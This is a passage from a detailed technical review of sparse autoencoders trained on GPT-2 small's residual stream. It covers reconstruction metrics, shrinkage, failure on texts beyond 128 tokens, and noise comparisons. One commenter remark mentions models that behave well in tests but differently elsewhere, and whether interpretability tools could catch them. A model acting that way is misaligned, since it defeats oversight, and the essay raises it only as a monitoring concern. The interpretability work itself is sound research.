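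Bloom was happy with the release's histograms, which had few dead latents at most layers and very few dense ones. In *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, Bloom wrote that the dense latents disappear after layer 5 and that the right-hand peak grows with each layer. Bloom thought later layers might contain more features and suggested training larger dictionaries there. When Anthropic made its dictionaries larger in 2023, the peak near −4 grew and moved left, towards rarer latents.

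The dictionaries from layer 3 on are denser than Bloom's guide recommends. If every latent stayed within the guide's upper limit of firing on 1 token in 1,000, L0 could not exceed 24.6, and it is higher than that in all of these layers. At layer 9, an average of 71 latents are active on each token, and at least 46 of those must come from latents that fire more often than the limit. This isn't necessarily a fault, since Bloom said that the right range varies with the model and the size of the dictionary.

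About 17,900 latents in the release, or 6 per cent, are dead, and 96 per cent of the dead latents are in layers 0 to 3.

The number of latents found alive depends on the sample size. Marks tested two of the dictionaries on 8,192 tokens and found fewer live latents than Bloom had. Marks and Bloom agreed that the sample was too small. A latent that fires on 1 token in 10,000 has a 44 per cent chance of not firing in 8,192 tokens. Yin and colleagues used about 4.1 million tokens at layer 6 and found 100 per cent of the latents alive, as Bloom had.

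### Variance explained

The unexplained share of the variance grows from 0.85 per cent at layer 0 to 8.88 per cent at layer 10, then shrinks to 6.70 per cent at layer 11. Marks found a mistake in how Bloom had calculated these figures. The total variance should be the squared distance of the vectors from their average, but the code used their squared distance from zero. That makes the total too large, because

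average of ‖x‖² = variance + ‖average of x‖².

Skipping the centring divides the reconstruction error by too large a number, so the SAE looks better than it is. In the earlier toy case, the vector's squared distance from zero is 26, twice its squared distance from the average, so the unexplained share halves from 3.8 per cent to 1.9. Without centring, an SAE can even score well with no active latents, just by using b_dec to reproduce the average.

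Bloom accepted the point, recalculated the figures for the two layers that Marks had tested (1 and 7) and got "very similar results". Bloom didn't give the new numbers or say whether the other ten layers also gave similar results.

Yin and colleagues' measurements allow a rough check on all twelve SAEs. They report squared error instead of variance explained. This error must be the average over the vector's 768 numbers, although they describe it as the sum. At layer 11 they give 1.757, while the active latents there should add up to a vector with a squared length of at least about 1,200. If 1.757 were the sum, the SAE would be missing about 0.1 per cent of the variance, far below Bloom's 6.7 per cent. Multiplying by 768 gives 1,349. If that is 6.7 per cent of the variance, a typical centred vector has a length of about 142.

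The same calculation at the other layers gives lengths that rise smoothly, from about 4 at layer 0 and 36 at layer 1 to 52 at layer 6 and 98 at layer 10. The active latents could produce all of these lengths. A serious centring error at one layer would probably have broken this trend, so Bloom's figures look about right. However, the lengths are rough, and the training log implied a longer vector at layer 11, of about 220.

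Even when correct, a figure for variance explained weights every part of the vector equally, although some parts affect GPT-2 small's predictions more than others. In Bloom's results, the layer-3 SAE leaves less variance unexplained than the layer-4 SAE (3.0 per cent against 4.2) but does more damage to the model's predictions. The layer-11 SAE also explains more variance than the layer-10 SAE but has a worse substitution loss. From layer 4 to layer 9, the unexplained share nearly doubles while the substitution loss hardly changes.

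When Yin and colleagues fine-tuned the layer-3 SAE, its squared error fell by only 4 per cent, but the increase in loss it caused fell by 64 per cent. A small part of the error must have been causing most of that increase. Someone who picks a layer by its variance explained could therefore easily make a bad choice.

### What the L1 penalty takes away

Part of the reconstruction error comes from shrinkage. By the earlier formula, the L1 penalty subtracts the same amount from every latent that is active on a token and sets any feature weaker than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.5, a feature of strength 3 comes out at 2.5, one of strength 1 comes out at 0.5, and one of strength 0.4 comes out at 0.

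Shrinkage also distorts the relative strengths of features. In this example, a feature that is really three times as strong as another appears five times as strong. The penalty also removes weak features, which partly explains a low L0. A heavier penalty removes more of them and weakens the rest further. This might be why the trimmed SAE with an L0 of 50 beat the one trained to an L0 of 10, although nobody tested that explanation.

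A commenter on Bloom's post noticed that the reconstructions are shorter than the original vectors, as expected from shrinkage, and that the gap is larger in later layers. The commenter suggested freezing the encoder after training, which keeps L0 constant, and then retraining either the decoder or a multiplier for each latent. This would help, but a multiplier can't fully undo a subtraction. For example, multiplying by 1.2 restores an activation of 2.5 to its original 3, but raises one of 0.5 only to 0.6.

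Shrinkage probably causes less of the error than that formula suggests. If the latents were perpendicular, shrinkage would account for 5.6 of the 6.7 percentage points of unexplained variance at layer 11. But when Yin and colleagues fine-tuned that SAE without an L1 penalty and kept L0 about the same, the squared error fell by only 17 per cent. Their fine-tuning was short and may have left some shrinkage, but if the formula were roughly right, the error should have fallen several times as much.

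### How much the loss rises

Inserting one SAE raises GPT-2 small's loss from about 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57, depending on the layer. Perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss, rises from about 27 to 28 with the SAE at the first layer and to 35.5 with it at the last. At layers 3 to 9, the loss rises by 0.14 to 0.18, which makes perplexity 15 to 20 per cent higher.

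When Marks could not reproduce these losses, Bloom first suspected that they were noisy because they came from one very small batch at the end of training. A second evaluation on more batches showed no problems, and text that Bloom generated with a reconstruction in place seemed about as good as text generated without it.

Others have since confirmed the figures. Logan Riggs saw similar reconstruction. Marks reproduced Bloom's results after limiting the test to 128 tokens of context, the length used in training. The SAEs perform much worse on longer texts. Yin and colleagues then measured all twelve SAEs on 128-token stretches of OpenWebText, computing the loss over about 410,000 tokens.

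| Layer | L0, Bloom | L0, Yin and colleagues | Rise in loss, Bloom | Rise in loss, Yin and colleagues | Loss recovered, Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.24 | 13 | 0.02 | 0.021 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 14.68 | 15 | 0.03 | 0.019 | 99.6% |
| 2 | 18.80 | 19 | 0.07 | 0.066 | 98.6% |
| 3 | 25.75 | 26 | 0.18 | 0.162 | 98.4% |
| 4 | 33.14 | 34 | 0.14 | 0.124 | 99.1% |
| 5 | 43.61 | 44 | 0.15 | 0.141 | 98.9% |
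| 6 | 49.68 | 52 | 0.14 | 0.142 | 98.6% |
| 7 | 57.29 | 59 | 0.15 | 0.153 | 98.5% |
| 8 | 65.47 | 67 | 0.15 | 0.156 | 98.0% |
| 9 | 71.10 | 72 | 0.15 | 0.162 | 98.8% |
| 10 | 53.79 | 55 | 0.22 | 0.211 | 97.4% |
| 11 | 59.16 | 60 | 0.27 | 0.243 | 96.3% |

The two sets of losses agree to within 0.03 at every layer, and Bloom's rounding of the intact model's loss to 3.3 could explain a gap of that size. The odd bump at layer 3 also appears in both. This is good evidence that Bloom's figures are sound for short stretches of web text, with the small reservation that Bloom trained the SAEs on OpenWebText too, so some test passages may have been in the training data.

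Yin and colleagues report a slightly higher L0 at every layer. They used a larger sample and left out the marker that opens each stretch of text, and either choice could shift the average a little. Their column may also describe the fine-tuned SAEs, which they matched closely to the originals. Elsewhere they give 51 for Bloom's layer-6 SAE and 52 for the fine-tuned version, and their list of all twelve layers gives 52 for layer 6.

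They also measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the reconstruction. This captures any change in the predicted probabilities, whereas in the loss, changes that happen to help predict the next token cancel some of the harmful ones. If GPT-2 small itself had written the test text, the expected rise in loss would equal the KL divergence from the intact predictions to the altered ones. On real text, the divergence is a little larger than the rise in loss at every layer (e.g. 0.165 against 0.142 at layer 6), so the loss slightly understates how much the SAE changes the model's behaviour.

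*Shaped SAEs*, a later paper that uses the layer-7 SAE as a baseline, gives that SAE's L0 as about 62 in the text and about 54 in a table. Bloom reports 57.29, and Yin and colleagues report 59. The 62 may come from different text, because the paper trains and evaluates its own dictionaries on the Pile, a broader collection than OpenWebText. The 54 may have been copied from the wrong row, since Bloom's figure for layer 10 is 53.79. The paper's own layer-7 dictionaries are meant to match Bloom's sparsity and allow up to 64 active latents. If the baseline's true L0 is about 58, they may use around 10 per cent more latents per token, which would give them a small advantage.

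### Why 98 per cent can mislead

The last column in the comparison with Yin and colleagues is *loss recovered*, which makes residual-stream SAEs look good because it compares them with deleting the whole stream, an easy baseline to beat. Their measurements show that this baseline also varies by layer. The SAEs at layers 2 and 6 both recover 98.6 per cent of the loss, but the layer-2 SAE raises the loss by 0.066 and the layer-6 SAE raises it by 0.142.

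The scores are equal because deleting the stream does more damage at layer 6 than at layer 2. Dividing the increase in loss caused by each SAE by the unrecovered 1.4 per cent shows that deletion adds about 4.7 to the loss at layer 2 and about 10 at layer 6. At layer 6, that would take the model's loss above 13, whereas guessing uniformly among the 50,257 tokens gives 10.8. The layer 6 score therefore compares the SAE with a baseline worse than random guessing. Loss recovered is a poor way to compare layers in this release, and a figure in the high nineties is weak evidence of good reconstruction by itself.

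### Is a rise of 0.3 small?

Bloom's post called the reconstruction scores "pretty good", and a commenter objected. The commenter recalled that an increase of 0.3 in loss on the Pile is roughly the difference between the 2.8-billion-parameter and 410-million-parameter versions of Pythia, a family of open language models. If that comparison applies here, one SAE could undo the benefit of making a model nearly seven times as large.

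The commenter also pointed out that this is the effect of a single SAE. A researcher who wants to trace features through the whole model may need all twelve at once, and their errors could add up or even compound. If Yin and colleagues' twelve increases added up, they would total 1.6 and the perplexity would be about 134. The total could be smaller if the SAEs all miss the same information. Bloom had not tried more than one at a time, but had once or twice seen errors from an early layer spread to later ones.

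Another commenter guessed that the Pythia comparison was about right but didn't think it could be exact. Bloom's figures come from OpenWebText and the Pythia ones from the Pile, and the two model families tokenize text differently. The loss is an average per token, so a tokenizer that produces shorter tokens can lower it without the model being any better. There is no smaller GPT-2 to compare with the damaged model, so the commenter suggested attaching SAEs to GPT-2 Medium or Large and comparing the resulting models with the smaller ones in the family.

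The figure of 0.3 is also the largest rise in the table, 0.27, rounded up. A typical rise is about half as large. This weakens the comparison but doesn't refute it. Bloom accepted the criticism and agreed that the post should have called the scores pretty good "as compared to our previous results".

One participant thought the loss would matter only if the aim were to replace the model with an equally capable version built from SAEs. Explaining how the model does one narrow task, or watching for signs of lying, might not require good predictions on every kind of text.

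The original critic replied that success on a narrow task proves too little. In the extreme case, where we study only one token in one text, each layer has a single activation vector, which we can call a "feature". The reconstruction is then perfect, and a single number describes how the feature at one layer leads to the feature at the next. But this explanation is worthless because it doesn't apply to any other text. The critic argued that a real model must reuse general algorithms across many tasks, so if an SAE can't preserve the model's performance across all of them, its latents are probably not the variables those algorithms use.

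The other side answered that explanations of narrow tasks such as indirect object identification, unlike the one-token case, carry over fairly well to new prompts, including some designed to break them. One participant on that side also suggested that large models might work through a huge number of crude rules of thumb, with no general algorithm for an SAE to miss, but admitted that neither side could prove its view.

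The critic is right about the burden of proof, but the one-token example is too extreme to settle much. Many useful ranges of text lie between one token and all of OpenWebText, and a narrow task depends on how well the SAE works on the relevant range. The average loss doesn't measure that. In an earlier experiment on one layer of GPT-2 small, a commenter found that an SAE left the loss about the same on most examples but made it much worse on a long tail of others. The text for a narrow task could fall in either group.

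In a small experiment with a residual-stream SAE, Bloom kept only the strongest few latents in the reconstruction and checked where an attention head in the next step attended. Three latents were enough for the head to pick out "Mary" when the other name was "John", but it needed more when Bloom changed "John" to "Martha". Telling two similar names apart seems to depend on weaker latents, which shrinkage affects most. A narrow use of these SAEs therefore doesn't need a low average loss, but it does need its own test, with alternatives similar enough to be confused.

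## Do the figures hold on longer texts and other tasks?

Bloom's figures hold for texts of up to 128 tokens, the length Bloom trained on. The SAEs do far worse on longer texts. GPT-2 small accepts up to 1,024 tokens, so the published figures don't cover seven eighths of its positions. Researchers found this limit within a month of the release, after a disagreement in the comments under *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*.

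### The dispute over layers 1 and 7

Marks picked layers 1 and 7 more or less at random and tested their SAEs with separately written code. The first attempt used other text, so Marks repeated it on OpenWebText, the dataset Bloom had used.

| Layer | Measure | Bloom | Marks, first text | Marks, OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L0 | 14.68 | 17.5 | 15 |
| 1 | Total activation | 41.04 | 44 | 40 |
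| 1 | Variance explained | 98.37% | 92% | 95% |
| 1 | Substitution loss | 3.33 | 5.95 | 6.45 |
| 7 | L0 | 57.29 | 65.4 | 59.2 |
| 7 | Total activation | 138.05 | 137 | 125 |
| 7 | Variance explained | 93.08% | 82% | 86% |
| 7 | Substitution loss | 3.45 | 4.29 | 4.38 |

The two sets of results agree on sparsity but differ widely on loss. At layer 1, Marks's loss is 6.45, a perplexity of about 630, while Bloom's is 3.33, a perplexity of 28. Marks thought a bug was equally likely on either side. Bloom put the chance that a simple bug explained Marks's numbers at 80 per cent.

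Marks wondered whether Bloom had counted padding, the filler tokens that bring short texts up to a common length, since easy filler would make the loss look good. Bloom suspected that Marks had used the wrong activations or a different kind of text. But Marks had already checked that the activations matched those from TransformerLens, a standard library, and switching to OpenWebText made the loss slightly worse.

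Marks then suggested that Bloom evaluate one of Marks's SAEs to see whether their two programs gave it similar scores. Bloom got terrible results at first and reasonable ones after adding the decoder bias b_dec back to the activations, and concluded that Marks's code never subtracted it. Marks pointed to the line of code that subtracts the bias. Bloom applied the same correction to the rest of Marks's residual-stream SAEs, found that it helped only some of them, and withdrew the explanation.

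Logan Riggs loaded Bloom's SAEs, got results close to Bloom's, and noticed that performance dropped sharply beyond 128 tokens. Bloom's evaluation cut every text off at that length, while Marks's used texts of any length. Marks reproduced Bloom's results after applying the same cutoff, so both had measured the loss correctly, but on texts of different lengths.

It is still odd that Marks's L0 matched Bloom's from the start, because later measurements showed L0 rising steeply beyond 128 tokens. Marks's code may have computed L0 on shorter stretches of text than it used for the loss. The matching L0 did not guarantee that the reconstructions worked on the texts being tested.

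Marks was unsure which loss people should report. The SAEs did well at the task Bloom had trained them for, but anyone who used them in GPT-2 small on ordinary documents would soon get poor results. Marks suggested reporting the loss at both the training length and a longer one.

### Positions missing from training

The likely cause is GPT-2 small's table of learned position vectors. Bloom trained the autoencoders on sequences that used only the first 128 of the table's 1,024 vectors.

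The effect is easiest to follow at layer 0, where the input is x = t + q, the sum of a token vector t and a position vector q. The pre-activation of latent i then splits into a part that depends on the token and a part that depends on the position:

p_i = [w_i · (t − b_dec) + b_i] + w_i · q.

Suppose the bracket equals −0.5 for a token unrelated to the latent, and w_i · q never exceeds 0.3 at the first 128 positions. The sum is then at most −0.2 at those positions, so the latent correctly stays inactive. But if the vector for position 600 contributes 0.9, the sum is 0.4, so the latent activates on the wrong token and the decoder adds 0.4 d_i to the reconstruction. Nothing in training penalized this error, and with 24,576 latents, an unfamiliar position vector could activate many of them at once.

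In *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs* (2024), Bilal Chughtai and Yeu-Tong Lau tested Bloom's layer-0 SAE by varying either the token vector or the position vector while holding the other fixed. They found that the SAE's few position-tracking latents respond to late positions as if they were much earlier ones. The latents for particular tokens are steady up to position 127 and then become noisy, and some begin to fire on tokens they shouldn't respond to. For example, a latent for arrows such as "->" also fires on the word fragment "leep" late in a text.

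The reconstruction therefore lacks the new position vector and contains directions for tokens that aren't there. Chughtai and Lau note that its error can be much larger than that of a random vector of similar length. A random vector is nearly perpendicular to x, so its squared error is about 2‖x‖². Replacing x with zeros would give a squared error of only ‖x‖², so by this measure a failing SAE can be worse than no reconstruction.

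Marks had trained dictionaries on Pythia-70M, also with sequences of at most 128 tokens, and the one Marks checked did not break down on longer texts. Short training sequences alone are evidently not enough to cause the failure. Unlike GPT-2, Pythia adds no position vector to the residual stream. It uses rotary position embeddings, which encode position by rotating vectors inside the attention step.

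The comparison was not controlled, however, because Marks had also trained on texts of varying length, padded on the left to reach 128 tokens, and mentioned this as another possible reason for the difference. One commenter thought the failure required both learned position vectors and short training sequences, so changing either would fix it, but nobody in the discussion had tried changing only one.

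The position explanation is also less certain for the later layers. A reader of a later stress test proposed adding the true position vector back whenever the SAE's output replaced the activations. In reply, someone agreed that position was probably most of what the layer-0 SAE got wrong, but doubted that it explained the errors in the other layers, where the vectors are about ten times as long.

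The earlier estimates of vector length, about 4 at layer 0 and 36 at layer 1, support this doubt. Even if the position vector had length 4, losing it from a vector of length 36 would remove only about 1 per cent of the squared length. The layer-1 SAE already misses 1.6 per cent on short texts and works well, so missing position vectors alone can't explain a collapse there. False firing might explain it, and block 0 might also turn an unfamiliar position vector into a much larger unfamiliar signal. I think the position explanation is well supported at layer 0 and plausible but unproven at the other eleven layers.

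### How the damage grows with length

On 27 February 2024, 25 days after the release, Evan Anders and Bloom published a stress test of all twelve SAEs, *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*. They ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 tokens of OpenWebText with a context length of 1,024, and recorded L0, total activation and reconstruction error at each position. They also replaced the activations with their reconstructions, one layer at a time, and measured the rise in loss. The sample is about 98 full-length texts, so the average at any single position is noisy, but the effect they were looking for was very large.

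All these measures stayed reasonable up to about position 128 and then rose sharply. L0 rose along with the error, so at late positions the SAEs give a user more latents to read and a less accurate reconstruction of the activations.

The SAEs at late layers do the most damage on short texts, but on long texts the worst are at early layers, roughly 1 to 4. Marks's losses fit the long-text pattern, since the layer-1 SAE did much more harm than the layer-7 one. An error at an early layer passes through more blocks, but that can't be the whole reason, because the early SAEs also had the worst L0 and reconstruction error at their own layers.

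The SAEs also start to break down at different positions. In the comments, an author said that the last SAE stayed good up to about 200 tokens, while the first was good only up to the training length. The authors had looked only at positions that were powers of two, where everything past 128 looked terrible. Riggs suggested plotting every position, which revealed the slower decline at the later layers.

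Anders and Bloom found that activation vectors late in a text are very slightly shorter than earlier ones, so the SAEs' errors there don't come from activations growing too large. The error was more clearly related to position than to layer or vector length.

One commenter found the low losses up to about 200 tokens encouraging, but saw the other results as further evidence that SAEs fail on inputs even slightly unlike their training data. That would make them poor at catching a model that behaves well in tests but differently elsewhere. A reply objected that unusual behaviour doesn't have to involve unusual activations. That is fair, but ordinary text can also produce activations that these SAEs can't handle, as a long web page does.

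### One SAE feeding another

Anders and Bloom tested part of an earlier worry that the errors of several SAEs inserted at once would add up or compound. They replaced the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, ran the rest of the model, and used the SAE at each later layer to reconstruct the resulting activations. They averaged over only the first 100 tokens after the opening marker to keep the length problem from affecting the results.

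They reported the change in each later SAE's error as

(error with the earlier SAE inserted ÷ error without it) − 1,

so a value of 0 means no change and a value of 1 means that the error has doubled. Inserting an SAE at an early layer tended to raise the error later on. The layer-9 SAE suffered badly whichever earlier layer they replaced, and the layer-3 SAE did particularly badly after a replacement at layer 2. Most replacements also raised L0 in the later SAEs.

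Most replacements also made the later vectors modestly shorter. Shrinkage may contribute to this, but it doesn't explain the exceptions. Replacing layer 0 made every later vector longer, and the vectors at layer 11 usually got longer whichever layer was replaced.

The authors said they did not robustly understand these results. They speculated that layer 9 might perform some essential function that all the earlier SAEs fail to capture. Alternatively, the layer-9 SAE may just be more fragile. It has the highest L0 of the twelve, at 71, so it probably has more latents close to their firing thresholds, where a small change in the input can switch them on or off. Retraining the layer-9 SAE and repeating the test would help distinguish these explanations, and the authors listed a better layer-9 SAE among their ideas for further work.

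The experiment shows that a later SAE reconstructs activations less accurately when an earlier one has altered them. It measured reconstruction error with one SAE inserted at a time, so it doesn't give the loss with all twelve inserted, and the earlier sum of 1.6 remains a guess.

### Predicting a particular word

Average loss covers every token in a text, including many easy ones, so Anders and Bloom also used two benchmarks with a single right answer per question. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage from a novel. In the Children's Book Test, it predicts a word missing from the sentence that follows a 20-sentence story excerpt. The missing word here was always a common noun. They used 1,000 questions from each benchmark and replaced one layer at a time.

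| Benchmark | Passage | Intact model | SAE at an early layer | SAE at a late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Short | 26.6% correct | Little change | Appreciably worse |
| Children's Book Test | 20 sentences and a question | 41.9% correct | About 0% | About two thirds of the intact score |

LAMBADA passages mostly fit within 128 tokens, and the results follow the pattern for short texts, with more harm at later layers. The pattern reverses on the Children's Book Test, whose passages run well past 128 tokens. An SAE at an early layer leaves the model able to answer almost no questions, while at the late layers the model keeps about two thirds of its accuracy, scoring roughly 28 per cent.

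With 266 right answers to 1,000 questions, the LAMBADA score has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Late layers clearly do worse than early ones, but a gap of a point or two between neighbouring layers could be chance.

Anders and Bloom argued that LAMBADA provides different information from loss on web text, but part of their evidence is mistaken. They recalled that Bloom's losses had worsened at every layer up to layer 10 and improved at layer 11, and contrasted this with LAMBADA, where layer 4 had a lower loss than layer 3. The published losses also fall from layer 3 to layer 4 (3.48 to 3.44), and they rise from layer 10 to layer 11 (3.52 to 3.57). The pattern they remembered appears in Bloom's figures for variance explained. Loss is therefore higher at layer 3 than at layer 4 on both kinds of text, and the two tests agree more than Anders and Bloom thought.

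They had better evidence from individual questions, which they sorted into four groups by whether the model answered correctly before and after the replacement. All four groups had about the same spread of reconstruction errors and of changes in average loss. How much an SAE raised the loss over a passage was therefore a poor predictor of whether the model would still get the last word right.

The model sometimes gave the right answer only after the replacement, even though the SAE had lowered that answer's probability. This can happen when the probability of a competing word falls further. For example, if the SAE lowers the right word from 0.20 to 0.15 and the model's original first choice from 0.25 to 0.10, the right word becomes the first choice, provided no other word is above 0.15. A careful test should record both accuracy and probabilities, because accuracy alone can miss this damage.

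No LAMBADA prompt did worse at every layer. The right answer's log-probability could rise at one layer and fall at another on the same prompt, and the change varied most at layers 3 and 9. A good result at layer 5 is therefore weak evidence that layer 8 will do well on the same prompt.

The paper also examines whether particular latents went with better or worse answers. It gives each latent two scores, based on the prompts where that latent was active in the last 32 tokens. The first is the average change in the right answer's log-probability over those prompts. The second adds 1 for each prompt where the log-probability held or rose and subtracts 1 for each where it fell. A latent active on four prompts with changes of −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and +0.9 would score +0.15 on the first and −2 on the second.

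Every layer had a small group of latents with a positive average, but far fewer had a positive count, so a few large gains produced many of the positive averages. These scores are correlations, so a latent may just be common on prompts that the SAE damages for some other reason. The authors suggested switching latents off one by one to find out which matter.

On the Children's Book Test, no latent had a positive count. A few layer-0 latents were active on almost every prompt, and the model never improved when they were active. This looks like the false firing that long texts cause at that layer, although this was not checked.

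### What to do about length and the first token

The simplest rule is to use texts of at most 128 tokens, including any opening marker. A user with longer documents can cut them into pieces and run each piece separately, so that positions restart at zero. GPT-2 small then can't use anything from earlier pieces, which rules out studying long-range behaviour with these SAEs. Someone working at the last layer might be able to use about 200 tokens, but would need to measure the loss at each position first.

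Looking only at one token near the end of a long text doesn't avoid the problem, because that token's activations still contain the unfamiliar position information. Browsing labels won't reveal the problem either, because Neuronpedia built its pages for these latents from 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, so the example passages all come from the range where the SAEs work. A latent that seems to detect only arrows in those examples may still fire on "leep" at position 600.

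GPT-2 small's residual-stream vectors are much longer at the first token, an opening marker, than at later tokens, and Anders and Bloom warn that averages must exclude it. Including it would severely distort measures based on squared error. If the first vector were 30 times as long as each of the other 127, its squared length would be 900 times as large as each of theirs, and it would supply 900/(900 + 127), or about 88 per cent, of the total squared length. Variance explained would then mostly measure how well the SAE reconstructs one uninformative token.

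The safest procedure is to keep the marker in the text, leave its original vector in place during a substitution, and compute every score from the remaining tokens. Later tokens can attend to the marker, so removing it could change their activations. Users who compare two sets of SAEs should follow the same procedure for both.

On some Children's Book Test prompts, Anders and Bloom found unusually long activation vectors at about layers 2 to 5, even before they inserted an SAE. Replacing these vectors lowered the correct answer's probability especially sharply. They could not tell whether the prompts also differed from the training text in some other way. Plotting vector lengths can reveal such outliers before anyone relies on an average over a new kind of text.

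### Did longer training texts fix it?

The obvious fix is to train on longer sequences. Bloom promised in the comments to start such runs, and Anders and Bloom called the change "low-hanging fruit", though they said good SAEs might be harder to train on long texts. Bloom had informally noticed that the number of active latents sometimes rises later in a prompt. If so, SAEs trained on short texts have an easier task, and a version trained on longer ones might have worse metrics at the same L0.

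Fixing the SAEs for longer texts should not require more data. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, Bloom's 300 million training tokens would still include each position about 293,000 times, compared with 2.3 million times with sequences of 128. Chughtai and Lau suggested fine-tuning the existing SAEs on a small amount of longer text, which would take less training than starting over, but they didn't try it.

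The settings of later releases on Neuronpedia show no sign of a fix for GPT-2 small. Bloom's set still has its original context size of 128, and a later set for the model's attention outputs has the same. OpenAI's residual-stream SAEs for the model have a context size of 64, so by the position argument they could begin to fail even earlier in a text, though a different training method might change how badly they fail.

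Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs have a context size of 1,024, but they were trained on Gemma 2, which uses rotary position embeddings. Good performance from them on long texts would not show that training on longer sequences fixes the fault in GPT-2 small, because Marks's Pythia dictionary avoided the fault without it. The decisive test would be to retrain Bloom's SAEs with the same settings on 1,024-token sequences and compare the losses at each position. Each layer would take about three hours and cost a dollar or two.

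## Are the reconstruction errors harmless?

A reconstruction can be close to the original vector and still change what GPT-2 small predicts, because later blocks depend on some directions much more than others. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee called the Bloom release's errors pathological after finding that they changed the model's predictions two to four times as much as random errors of the same size. Later researchers traced most of this gap to the kind of random error Gurnee used. The SAE errors still harm the model's predictions, but they look much less unusual when compared with more realistic noise.

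Gurnee measured the changes with KL divergence, the average of ln(p/q) over all possible next tokens, weighted by p. A token's probability is p in the intact model and q after the replacement. The divergence is zero if the probabilities don't change. If the model gives two tokens 50 per cent each and the replacement changes this to 90 and 10 per cent, the divergence is 0.51.

Gurnee preferred this measure to the loss because it also captures shifts among wrong answers, such as when the model's top prediction changes from "river" to "money" and neither is right. A commenter wasn't sure that such shifts matter, since they could be noise that doesn't need explaining. The choice of measure made little difference here, because Gurnee found a similar gap in the loss.

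### Random errors of the same size

For each token, Gurnee measured the distance ε between the original vector x and its reconstruction x̂. Gurnee then replaced x with a vector the same distance away in a random direction and ran the rest of the model. The random vector and x̂ have the same squared error, so variance explained is the same for both.

The test covered 2 million tokens of text and made the replacement at every token, one layer at a time. Depending on the layer, the reconstruction produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random point. The whole distribution shifted, so a few extreme tokens weren't responsible. The SAEs' failure on longer texts can't explain the result either, because the sequences were 128 tokens long.

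Gurnee also tested a set of SAEs for GPT-2 small's attention outputs, where the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. A ratio of 0.9 means the reconstruction does slightly less harm than the noise. Gurnee had expected a smaller gap there. An attention SAE replaces what one step adds to the residual stream, while Bloom's SAEs replace everything the earlier blocks have added.

### What the controls rule out

Several other replacements helped to narrow down the cause.

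| Replacement for x | What differs from x | Change in predictions |
|---|---|---|
| x̂ | Length and direction | Large |
| x̂, stretched to the length of x | Direction | Slightly larger |
| x, shortened to the length of x̂ | Length | Almost none |
| Random point at distance ε | A random error of the same size | Much smaller than for x̂ |
| Random vector at the same angle to x as x̂ | A random change of direction | Much smaller than for x̂ |

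The reconstructed vectors are too short, but the third row shows that the shortening alone does almost no harm. This makes sense because GPT-2 rescales the vector before each block uses it.

Gurnee's conclusion that shrinkage was not the cause goes slightly too far, because the control rules out only lost length. Shrinkage also distorts the relative strengths of features, as in the earlier example where strengths of 3 and 1 came out at 2.5 and 0.5. If the two features are perpendicular, stretching the result to its original length gives 3.10 and 0.62, so the weaker one is still much too weak. A commenter who had proposed retraining SAEs to correct shrinkage similarly said that correcting the length was close to that method but not quite the same.

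Another possibility was that errors build up across a text, since an SAE may make related mistakes on neighbouring tokens, while Gurnee's random errors were independent. To test this, Gurnee replaced only the vector at position 32 in each of 16,000 texts and tracked the predictions over the next 16 tokens. Both kinds of error did less harm than before, but the reconstruction still caused more than twice as much KL divergence as the random errors at that token and at the next one, except at the next token for layer 11.

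Gurnee also compared individual layer-6 reconstructions at position 48 with 500 random draws each. Many were about as harmful as the average draw, but many others were far more harmful. A layer's ratio therefore doesn't reliably predict how harmful the error is for a particular token.

The best predictor of a token's gap at one layer was its gap at other layers. Since Bloom trained each layer's SAE separately, some tokens must be difficult for several SAEs. Across all tokens, Gurnee found essentially no correlation between a token's frequency and its gap. A commenter suspected that the difficult tokens were rare ones, and Gurnee's list of the worst tokens seemed to support this. But the list included tokens that appeared as few as five times, and averages over so few cases are often extreme by chance.

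### Missing features or gentle noise?

One explanation is that the SAEs leave out features the model uses. A squared error of 4 could come from missing one feature of strength 2 completely, or from getting four features wrong by 1 each. If an error smaller than 1.5 in a feature has no effect on later blocks, only the missing feature affects them. Random noise resembles the second case because it spreads thinly over many features.

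Gurnee suggested that the L1 penalty might make SAEs drop features that are very often active or tend to occur together. For example, a mention of Central Park might activate features for the park, New York City, New York State and the United States, and all four would add to the penalty. Gurnee also estimated that an SAE needs about 20 active latents to represent a token's position accurately. Bloom's layer-0 SAE averages only 12, so it can't do this. Yet it raises the loss less than almost any other SAE in the release, so losing some information about position may do little harm on short texts.

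The other explanation is that Gurnee's noise disrupted the model too little. The noise was isotropic, meaning that every direction was equally likely. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and changes in the rest may have little effect on the model. Gurnee gave the example of a 1,000-dimensional space in which the activations occupy only 500 dimensions. Half of the noise's squared length would then fall in the other 500, where it would have little effect.

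We can estimate how much of the noise would have to leave the model's output unaffected. KL divergence is zero when nothing changes and can't be negative, so for small changes it grows roughly with the square of their size. In Gurnee's example, an error confined to the 500 useful dimensions would therefore raise KL divergence twice as much as isotropic noise of the same length. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, a ratio of 2.2 would need about 350 useful dimensions, and a ratio of 4.5 would need about 170. This assumes that the model is equally sensitive to all the useful dimensions and insensitive to the others, which is surely too simple, but the numbers aren't absurd.

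A third reading, from the comments, is that the gap is tentative evidence in favour of SAEs. A model that uses superposition may need to tolerate small disturbances, because its features interfere with one another. A random error is nearly perpendicular to any one feature direction, so an error of the same length entirely along that direction changes the dot product with it about 28 times as much. If an SAE has found the right features but gets their strengths slightly wrong, its errors will therefore do more harm than random ones.

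Gurnee liked the argument but thought it too simple. It seems to imply that reconstructions are always much worse than the random draws, but many of the layer-6 reconstructions weren't.

### More realistic noise

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel gave an early reason to distrust isotropic noise. They disturbed the vectors entering block 1 of GPT-2 small and measured how the predictions changed. Isotropic directions changed them much less than directions based on random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Covariance describes how much the activations vary in each direction and which numbers vary together. If one number has a variance of 100 and another has a variance of 1, isotropic noise disturbs both equally, while noise with matching covariance puts 99 per cent of its expected squared length into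 the first.

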